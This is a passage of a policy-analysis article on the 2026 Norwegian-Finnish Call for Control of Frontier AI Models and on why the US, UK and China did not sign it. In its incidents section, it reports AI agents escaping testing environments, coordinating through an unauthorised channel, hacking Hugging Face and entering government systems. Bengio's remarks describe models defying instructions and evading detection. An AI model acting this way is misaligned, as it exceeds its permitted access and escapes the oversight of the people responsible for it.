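# Why the United States, the United Kingdom and China did not sign the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI

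## What the statement asks for and who signed it

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (the Call) is a joint statement that the leaders of Norway and Finland published on 21 September 2026. Heads of state and government were arriving in New York for high-level week, when they speak at the UN General Assembly each September. The Call concerns frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Leaders or ministers of 20 countries endorsed it at launch, as did the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The United States, the United Kingdom and China did not endorse it.

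Those three absences stand out because most of the few companies that build frontier models are American, and *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) calls China "the other major player in developing AI". The UK has less of the industry, but its government runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models.

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, initiated the Call and announced it together on 21 September. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, covered the Norwegian side of the launch for the broadcaster NRK. News reports have sometimes credited the Call to the wrong government. The Dutch government published its own copy on 22 September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported it as a Dutch release.

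### The incidents and warnings behind it

The signatories write that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They name no incident, company or country. The closest match is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share open-source AI models, and it fits every part of their description. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the attack just as the General Assembly opened, and the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the panel's account. A swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the platform.

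Two similar cases became public too late for the sentence to refer to them openly. On 23 September Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister and a signatory, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that its agents had entered websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC, the American markets regulator, in the middle of the year (Görgen 2026, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*). Albanese may have known of the Australian case when he signed. The other leaders knew of the Hugging Face attack, which was probably enough to prompt the sentence.

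Warnings from inside the industry seem to have influenced Støre at least as much. The Norwegian news agency NTB interviewed him in mid-September for an article that Digi.no published as *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026; roughly, "AI warnings have got Støre phoning abroad"). He told the agency that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of what they produced. A week before the interview, Evan Hubinger, a researcher and team leader at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had warned publicly about the speed of development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown, and Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fully supported him. The Call came out five days after the interview.

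### The three requests

The Call centers on three numbered requests, each to a different audience. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full wording.

The signatories first ask companies to develop "transparent safety protocols" that must include pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. Pre-deployment testing means checking a model before release for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as helping someone make a weapon or trying to get round its instructions. Independent evaluation means that qualified people outside the company do the testing, and they must have "sufficient access to assess risks". Without that condition, a company could let outsiders only type questions into the finished product for an afternoon and count that as an evaluation.

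The signatories describe the testing as "mandatory", the strongest word in the Call. It is a slightly odd word to use in a request to companies, which cannot make anything mandatory for one another. Legislatures can, but none of the signatories promises a law. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story published by The Jakarta Post, said the leaders urged "binding" safety measures. They do want binding measures, but the Call itself binds no one, including the signatories.

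The Call's second request is that governments and regional organisations, such as the EU, coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. This would mean telling other governments or a common body when an AI system fails in a serious way, much as aviation authorities circulate findings after a crash. The Call does not say how serious an incident must be, who would receive the report or how soon. It also asks governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Earlier, it says that oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI. This language probably made the Call easier to sign for Kenya and South Africa, which have little frontier industry to regulate and good reason to fear being shut out of the industry elsewhere.

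In the third request the signatories turn to the UN's members, who are to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". The institution would have three jobs:

- It would set standards.
- It would enable verification, meaning ways for one state to check that another state or a company is keeping to agreed rules.
- It would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of AI ability agreed in advance that triggers a response once a model reaches it. A threshold might be, for instance, the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The signatories propose no thresholds of their own.

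A government that agrees to "explore" creating an institution agrees only to discuss whether to have one. The institution would also have modest powers. It could call states to a meeting, but the signatories do not suggest that anyone there could stop a company from training or releasing a model.

Public accounts of this request went further than its wording. In a fact box supplied to NRK, NTB wrote that the institution could summon *states that cross the limits*, which makes it sound like a court. In the English text, the states meet when AI capabilities cross the thresholds. Stubb also went further than his own text. In the Finnish-language launch release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), he encourages UN members to take action so that such bodies exist, and omits the word "explore". One guess is that the statement used the softer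 verb so that countries as different as Spain and Bahrain would sign it.

The signatories do not ask for a pause or for a licence requirement to build frontier models. Støre said at the launch that development must move at a pace that lets people keep control of it, but none of the three points makes a request about pace. Stubb said the choices were to compete, cooperate or pull back, and he chose cooperation.

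The Call also has no legal force. It has no articles, deadlines, budget or penalties, and no parliament will ratify it. "Signatory" is used loosely here for a leader or minister who endorsed the text, and a signatory who ignored it would break no legal duty. When an NRK interviewer asked Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, what a call like this changes, he more or less conceded its limits. He said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political tool they had when the research frontier lies with a few companies in a few countries.

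Because the statement has no legal force, signing it would have created almost no legal obligations for the United States, the United Kingdom or China. A wish to avoid new obligations therefore cannot explain much by itself. If any of the three objected, it was more likely to the direction of the text, or to its authors and venue.

### The UN bodies it builds on, and the Security Council meeting

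The "existing international mechanisms" in the third request are new. One is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gathers evidence and publishes briefs, including the one that covers the Hugging Face attack. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, co-chairs it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments talk to one another and to companies, researchers and campaigners. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Its recurring themes were the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, capacity building, human rights and child protection, and international cooperation. The next session is due in New York in May 2027. Neither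 body writes binding rules or inspects companies, so the institution that the signatories want UN members to explore would do work that no UN body does now.

Interest in AI at the UN had grown quickly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements during the 2026 General Debate, compared with five delegations that raised it four years earlier.

On 23 September, two days after the launch, the Security Council took up the subject. China, France, Russia, the UK and the US each hold a permanent seat and a veto there. France held the rotating presidency that month and used it to call a ministerial meeting, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the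 matter belonged before a body concerned with war and peace because AI spreads dangerous expertise in cyberattack, biology and chemistry to people who would otherwise lack it.

Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Council as outside speakers. Amodei and Delangue were to join by video link, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest summary of their remarks.

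Bengio told ministers that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, which goes well beyond anything in the Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He asked for fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He then wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states check one another's commitments, and a notification system for incidents that affect global security.

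Delangue, the victim of the July attack, drew a somewhat different lesson from it. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that outsiders could learn from an attack. But he also warned against fear-based talk and science-fiction imagery. He worried most about unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest, and he wanted more open-source AI as a remedy.

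This overlaps a good deal with the Call. All four speakers wanted more disclosure of incidents, and the heads of two leading American laboratories asked for common international standards. The US government was far less enthusiastic. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, briefly summarises what each of the main state speakers said. The American representative said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, China's ambassador appealed for solidarity and cooperation, and the British foreign secretary wanted regulation in place so that people could enjoy the benefits of AI. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on controls for itself, and that any international dialogue should run between governments and by consensus. Barrot urged countries to write common rules within the UN.

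### Who signed

The launch list has 22 names. Eleven of the countries are usually counted as European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain and Moldova. The other nine are Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia. A president or head of government signed for most countries, while foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

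That makes 20 countries, though reports have given 20, 21 and 22. The totals differ because Finland appears twice, as both Stubb and the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, signed, and because Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, which is not a country. The release from the President of the Republic of Finland correctly says "22 leaders from 20 countries", if von der Leyen is counted as a leader. Stanciuc wrote of 21 countries plus the Commission, which is the total if Finland is counted twice. Another country could also have joined overnight, but she mentions none. Counting every name on the list as a country gives 22.

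Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's member states. Eight of the 27 signed for themselves, and the other 19, including France, were not on the list of signatories.

The signatories are mostly middle powers, states with significant diplomatic or economic weight that are not superpowers. No permanent member of the Security Council signed, and Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries that did. On 22 September Stanciuc listed France, Japan and India as missing, along with the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Sweden, Italy, Brazil, South Korea and more than 160 other UN members were also absent from the launch list. The organisers put the list together quickly, so a missing name is weak evidence of opposition. The reasons for the American, Chinese and British absences have to be inferred from what those governments said and did. The United States rejects international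 control of AI, China backs governance through the UN, and the United Kingdom has proposed its own route through the G20.

France's absence from the Finnish list reveals little about its position on the Call. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes an emerging alliance on AI among the leaders of Canada, France and Norway. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, had been discussing AI regulation with Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, around the time Carney agreed to join the Call. Two days after the launch, France chaired a Security Council meeting on the same risks. It is unconfirmed whether France had signed by 24 September, since the Finnish list records only the launch-day signatories and neither of Xinhua's reports on the meeting mentions a French endorsement.

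The same snapshot is the best official record of who signed, so later additions are hard to establish. The organisers kept the Call open and urged leaders of other countries to join, but there is no sign that the US, China or the UK has done so. For Britain, there is also some indirect evidence that it had not joined by 12 November, when its AI minister and Micaelsen signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The statement sets out plans for closer work between AISI and its Norwegian counterpart on testing and evaluation. It does not mention the Call, though it would have been a natural place to do so if Britain had joined. It also refers to finding ways for "UK and Norwegian initiatives" to reinforce cooperation, which reads as if the two governments had separate projects.

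On 9 November, a group of governments, researchers and AI companies issued a later declaration in Paris that could be confused with the Call because of its similar name. Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the group pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Stubb took part by video. The two documents overlap in subject, but endorsing the Paris declaration does not mean endorsing the Call.

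It is unclear whether Støre and Stubb ever asked Washington, Beijing or London to sign, so a missing signature does not necessarily mean that a government rejected the text. The Finnish release lists those who joined and invites others, but does not list whom the organisers had approached. Canada's is the only recruitment on record. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he texted Carney and within ten minutes had the reply, "Of course. We're in." Leaders and aides in the group told the same reporters that the US was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving its stock market and growth. Støre, paraphrasing Donald Trump, said he heard him saying "The only thing that matters is beating China in the competition." This suggests Støre had little hope of an American signature, whether or not he asked for one.

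## The United States: rejecting international control of AI

No American official seems to have explained publicly why the United States did not sign the Call, and none has said whether Norway or Finland asked it to. It is fairly safe to infer from its wider AI policy that it did not sign because it rejects international control of AI. In the two days after the launch, President Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, both told the UN that the United States rejects such control, and Kratsios had said nearly the same thing there a year earlier. It is harder to know whether anyone in Washington read the text closely and disliked a particular line.

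### What Trump and Kratsios told the UN

Trump addressed the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the Call came out. He spoke for 37 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026), and brought up AI near the end, during a list of complaints about international bodies. *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (Griffing, 2026) reproduces that part at length.

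The list began with the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that writes rules for shipping, which Trump accused of secretly trying to introduce a global carbon tax. He then moved on to the International Criminal Court, which he called a rogue institution, UN human rights officials who criticise American immigration enforcement, and UNESCO. He told the delegates that there is "a right to remain a sovereign nation". In his next sentence on policy, he said the United States "also totally rejects" any attempt to create a scheme to control AI. He treated AI as another area where international officials want powers that belong to nations.

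Griffing quotes him as calling it a "global scheme". *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026) and *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) both give the phrase as "globalist scheme", which became the usual version. Trump did not say whose scheme he meant. The Call is an obvious candidate, but there were others that day. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had just asked for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, had called for regulation of AI and Big Tech in his own speech. The word "scheme" fits Guterres's framework rather better than the Call, whose signatories only want to explore an institution.

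Some of Trump's reasons had nothing to do with the UN. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", and that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change. He called the technology amazing but added that "we have to be careful", so he did not dismiss the risk entirely.

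Kratsios spoke the next day at the Security Council meeting that France had called. He said that worries about control of AI were no reason to pause its development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). The Center on International Cooperation also quoted his warning that international dialogue on AI, in the Security Council and other forums, "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

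Kratsios's position is more precise than Trump's. He objected to governments moving from discussing AI to governing it, but he did not object to discussion, and he told the other delegations that America wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI. Exploring an institution, as the Call proposes, is discussion, but an institution that sets standards and enables verification would be governance by almost any definition.

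### How the objections fit the text of the Call

Trump and Kratsios made four arguments between them, based on sovereignty, distrust of UN bodies, the race with China and economic growth. These arguments apply even to a non-binding document such as the Call. Signing it would still have put the president's name to three requests, some of which fit his policy much better than others.

The first request is for action by companies, most of them American. By signing, Trump would have been asking them for "mandatory" pre-deployment testing when his own officials had been arranging tests by agreement. The second asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and it is the only one that the US government could largely carry out by itself. Washington can hardly object to incident reporting in principle. Borenstein and Peltz note that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary,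 was discussing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents with China that same week. Kratsios's words rule out only the third request, for an international institution.

**Sovereignty** was Trump's first argument, but it is weaker in law than it sounds. The General Assembly could vote to set up an AI institution over American objections, but its resolutions are mostly recommendations, and it could not send inspectors into an American laboratory. The Security Council can impose duties on states, but the United States has a veto there. Any treaty that gave an institution real verification powers would bind only the countries that joined it, so the United States could have signed the Call, taken part in the exploration and still rejected the result.

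The shipping example helps explain the administration's worry. The maritime agency sets technical standards, which is also the first job the signatories want to give their institution. Once enough countries adopt the agency's rules, ports can enforce them on every ship that calls, including ships from countries that voted no. Similarly, if the European Union and a few other large markets wrote an international AI testing standard into their own laws, American companies would have to meet it to sell there. From Washington's perspective, an institution that can only set standards may still cost American firms money.

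Staying out does not prevent any of this, however. Other countries can still agree on a standard, and they would write it without the United States, whose government knows the most about the leading companies.

The White House may also have been bothered by the signatories' statement, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, that AI must be "developed and used in line with international law". The administration was a day away from urging every member of the International Criminal Court to resign, so it might not have treated the phrase as boilerplate, as most governments would, particularly since it covers military uses too.

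Critics of the sovereignty argument usually object instead that borders do not stop the dangers. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* points out that Kratsios, in his 2025 speech to the Security Council, did not explain how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic engineered with AI abroad or from a self-replicating cyberattack. This is a good objection to relying on national control alone, but a weaker argument for the Call, because the signatories propose no way to stop a determined group in a country that ignores them.

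**Distrust of UN bodies** applies to less of the Call, since only the third request mentions the UN. Companies could publish safety protocols and governments could exchange incident reports without involving a UN office, and Norway and Finland wrote the Call themselves. A government that objected only to the UN could have offered to support the first two points. Kratsios also extended his warning to other forums, so a different venue would probably not have persuaded the United States to sign.

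Trump's most frequent argument is the race with China. On 13 September, eight days before the launch, he told reporters in Dublin that he worried about ceding America's edge. He also said that winning would itself help with the risks, and he accepted that some regulation was needed without saying what kind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He was blunter on 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He said the people who wanted brakes were out to stop American progress.

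Much of this objection is to things the signatories did not request, such as a pause or the United States sharing its models with China. The independent evaluators they want could all be American.

But the argument has a stronger version, which Trump has not spelled out. If American companies held back each new model for a month of outside evaluation and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would shrink by about a month. The signatories' answer is verification, which would let each side check that the other was testing too. Verification does not exist yet, and they only propose to explore it. A US president who signed would be endorsing a smaller American lead now in the hope that an institution could later guarantee that both sides were testing. China had not asked for such an institution in those terms either.

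The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the United States is. Trump says it is ahead "by a lot". If he is right, the country could spend a month on testing and keep its lead, which weakens his case.

The objection about **economic growth** applies least to what the Call proposes. The Call opens by saying that AI can improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies, and none of its three points limits the size of models or the speed of their development. Testing and evaluation cost money and delay revenue, and a body that convenes states whenever a capability threshold is crossed might make investors nervous. Those costs would fall on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives were then asking the Security Council for common standards.

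The administration had a reply to that point by February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit whose declaration the United States refused to sign. He suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls the speech. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large laboratory can afford an evaluation that would bankrupt a start-up. It applies less to the Call, which is about frontier models, because few start-ups can afford to build those.

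### An older policy than the Call

The United States had taken this position well before Støre and Stubb wrote their text. Kratsios set it out in a speech at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, which approves of the speech, summarises it as saying there was no way the UN would dictate American policy on AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy for technology, rejected the premise that the UN would dictate policy. He said that regulation would stay in "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN's mechanisms would only provide platforms for cooperation, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The next day Pedro Sánchez, the Spanish prime minister, who signed the Call a year later, argued for the UN as the place to build agreement on AI.

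Gill's answer was accurate for the two bodies the UN was then setting up, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which regulates anything. It would be harder to give the same answer about the institution in the Call, because the signatories want to go a step beyond what the UN told Washington it was doing in 2025. An American official who already suspected drift could cite the third request as an example.

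Trump was more receptive to international verification in his own General Assembly speech in September 2025. He announced an American-led effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons using an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. No one would have inspected AI companies under this plan. Still, it suggests that Trump can accept international verification when the United States leads it and others are the ones being inspected.

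American opposition to the UN's AI bodies grew over the same period. In August 2025 the United States let the General Assembly create the panel and the Dialogue without a vote. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The panel is one of the existing bodies that the signatories want UN members to build on. By signing, the United States would have endorsed building something larger on a panel whose membership it had voted against seven months earlier. This may be the most concrete reason in the text for the United States not to sign, although no official has given it.

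Kratsios repeated the position in New Delhi the same month, when he led the American delegation to the India AI Impact Summit. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding, according to Common Dreams, that the administration had now said this many times. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) combines that rejection with a call for other countries to pursue "real AI sovereignty" and an offer to help them by exporting American technology.

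The American plan to sell models and equipment to other countries is an alternative response to the signatories' worry about unequal access to AI. A government that mainly lacks computing power might well find it more useful than a seat at a discussion in New York. But the plan does little for a government that wants to know whether the models are safe, because the seller would remain the main source of information about them.

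In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state who was with Kratsios in New Delhi, put forward the administration's own text, a "Declaration on AI Opportunity". The word "opportunity" follows a line that Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, traced back to Vance, who had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The administration does not object to declarations in general, but it wants them to focus on something other than safety, which is almost the only subject of the Call.

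Better drafting would therefore have been unlikely to win an American signature. Even if Støre and Stubb had dropped the word "mandatory" and left out the UN, they would still have been asking the US government for common international safety standards, which it had been refusing for a year.

### Intervention at home

The administration tells the UN that it will not constrain AI, but it has repeatedly stepped in to do so in the United States.

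In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal legislation on AI. News coverage concentrated on its plan to override state laws, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* (2026) counts five of the framework's seven pillars as calls for new federal action, on subjects such as child safety and AI-enabled fraud. The Call is about other dangers. By May, however, officials were also working on frontier models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, and that the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework under which the Pentagon would have to safety-test models before federal, state or local governments used them. The Pentagon's tests would be pre-deployment testing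 in the Call's sense, but only for models used by governments.

The administration then partly backed away when Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI testing at the last minute. He said that he disliked parts of it and did not want to slow the country down against China. A senior official told Politico that the order merely asked for the government to get a first look at new models, to make sure that bad actors could not exploit them. "It wasn't mandatory," the official said, according to The Daily Beast, but all the companies had agreed to comply. David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, had persuaded him to take a more hands-off approach.

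The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models, had a similar experience. It announced new testing agreements, and the White House soon had it take the announcement down. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported on 12 June that the AI order the administration did produce gave CAISI no role. CAISI is the closest American equivalent to Britain's AISI and would be the natural office to carry out the evaluations in the first request or receive incident reports under the second.

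The heaviest intervention came in June 2026, when two leading American models went offline for 18 days. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (18 June 2026) gives some background to what was probably the same episode. It mentions a letter imposing export controls and reports that Amazon approached Bessent with concerns about safety at Anthropic, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. A source described him as more reasonable towards the company than Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who had openly disliked it.

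If the export-control letter did take the models offline, the administration used a stronger power than any in the Call, under which the signatories' institution could hold a meeting when a model became dangerous. Export controls are a tool for deciding what may leave the country, and officials seem to have used this existing power because they had no general rule on unsafe models to apply. The companies concerned had no published threshold from which to work out in advance what would lead the government to act.

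Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House opposes regulation and shapes the industry through decisions about individual companies. That description suggests that Washington objects to oversight in general, not only to foreign oversight. Its objection to foreign oversight is certainly firmer, and no official has wavered on it. But if that were its only objection, the administration would presumably have built up CAISI and written its own testing rules, and it did neither. At home and abroad, it has most consistently defended its freedom to decide case by case.

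On that reading, the administration had a reason to dislike the Call besides its foreign origin. Mandatory tests, transparent protocols and agreed capability thresholds all determine in advance what will happen when a model turns out to be dangerous. If the administration prefers to decide each case by letter as it arises, as it did after a telephone call from Amazon, it would dislike the same commitments from Congress.

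American officials can act quickly and forcefully against a dangerous model, which may do more to protect people in other countries than a UN meeting would. But those countries' governments would have no say in the decision and no right to learn what the officials had found.

### The American argument over international rules

The White House's position is contested inside the United States, including by people who might be expected to support it. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Semafor, 25 September), Gold (2026) argued that the administration and its allies were "lonely" in insisting that AI must accelerate without government ground rules. Gold contrasted even Xi's position with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is".

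The heads of American AI companies are her best evidence. Altman told the Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Both wanted governments to set safeguards and to prevent the technology's power from concentrating in one company or country. Their opposition to such concentration conflicts with Trump's aim of winning outright, even though their own companies would be the winners. Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, interpreted their appearance as putting them directly at odds with the president. Their statements do not amount to an endorsement of the Call. Companies were not invited to sign it, and a chief executive can favour common standards without wanting a new UN institution to write them.

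Some of Trump's supporters also want more control. More than 60 of them, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, wrote to him in May 2026 asking the government to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Government approval goes further than what the signatories of the Call ask for. But the approval would come from the American government, and there is no reason to think that Bannon wants the UN involved. The letter shows that a president could adopt the substance of the first request under another name without offending this part of his base.

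The administration's defenders have a better case than the word "lonely" implies. The United States was far from alone on the Call, since most UN members were also missing from the launch list, and Russia's stand at the Security Council was close to the American view of sovereignty. According to the Lexington Institute, Kratsios was respectfully saying what any leading power would say, that it will not let an international body set its policy on a technology in which it means to stay ahead. Axios reported in May that the prevailing belief in the White House was that America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light. For someone who holds that belief and thinks a Chinese victory would be the real catastrophe, refusing to slow down is a safety position of a sort.

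Gold is more convincing about risk than about the Call. Many governments that did not sign still spoke at the UN as though AI needed some new rules. Trump was unusual in dismissing the worry itself. On 26 September he compared predictions of an AI disaster to climate change and the investigation of his 2016 campaign's links with Russia, all of which he called hoaxes. This is also inconsistent with his officials' conduct, since they would have had no reason to want a first look at new models if they believed that the danger was a hoax.

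The midterm elections on 3 November do not seem to have changed the administration's position. *Ber amerikanske myndigheter bremse utviklingen* (Røise, 2026, Digi.no) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking the American authorities on 1 December to slow AI development "before it is too late", which they would hardly need to do if the White House had changed its mind. A president can endorse or ignore a statement like the Call without consulting Congress, and Trump stays in office until January 2029 regardless of the midterm results. Congress could still meet the Call's first request without the United States signing it, by making pre-deployment testing mandatory, but the bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

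## China: backing UN governance without signing

The United States and China "answered from opposite positions" when the Security Council discussed frontier AI on 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Neither had signed the Call. The American decision follows from American policy, but China's is harder to explain. China has asked for UN governance of AI since 2023, when it also supported talks on an international AI institution, which is close to what Støre and Stubb requested. The most likely explanation is that Beijing, which had launched its own AI organisation two months earlier, saw little to gain from signing a finished text that other governments had written. This is an inference from China's record, since no Chinese official is known to have explained the decision.

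### No stated reason

The Chinese government does not appear to have commented on the Call at all, and it is unknown whether Norway or Finland approached it.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, covered AI safeguards that week without mentioning the Call. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes Guterres, Trump, Macron, Lula and the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, none of whom was on the launch list. Xinhua's report on the Security Council meeting gave Chinese and foreign readers a neutral account of Amodei's proposals for verification and Bengio's for incident reporting, so its editors were not avoiding the ideas. They may have had instructions to ignore the Call, or they may have thought a non-binding statement by 20 mostly mid-sized countries was minor news.

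China's silence makes it less likely that Beijing saw the Call as a threat. The Foreign Ministry holds a press briefing on most working days, and its spokespeople readily attack foreign statements they consider hostile.

### What Chinese officials say about AI

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Kratsios. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, he backed the UN as the main channel for governing AI and wanted developing countries to have more say in it. He asked governments to keep improving their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also wanted them to align their rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a global framework with broad consensus.

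Much of Fu's speech was about power. He warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The article also reports that China wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight. Fu criticised countries that form exclusive "small circles" in technology and force others to choose sides.

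That last complaint seems aimed at American export controls on chips and American pressure on other governments to avoid Chinese technology, and probably not at the Call, which a small group of countries had published two days earlier. Fu made it while defending each country's right to choose its own AI products and suppliers, which the signatories do not interfere with.

Xi Jinping directly addressed the Call's main worry at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and he asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.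 MIRI compiled the memo to persuade readers that China would negotiate, so its selection favours that view, but the quoted words are Xi's.

Both men were building on the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short policy document that Xi announced in October 2023. It says AI should always remain under human control and that governments should set up testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It opposes exclusive groups and the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. It also supports discussions within the UN framework on establishing an international institution to govern AI. That position differs little, if at all, from the Call's request to explore such an institution.

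China has taken this position in smaller settings too. Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, welcomed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue as important platforms when the UN launched them (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). China kept the same position after the Call. On 24 November 2026, Fu told the Security Council again that the UN should be the main channel and warned against "overstretching the concept of national security", as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports.

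### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also been building its own international AI organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. He warned delegates in Shanghai, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

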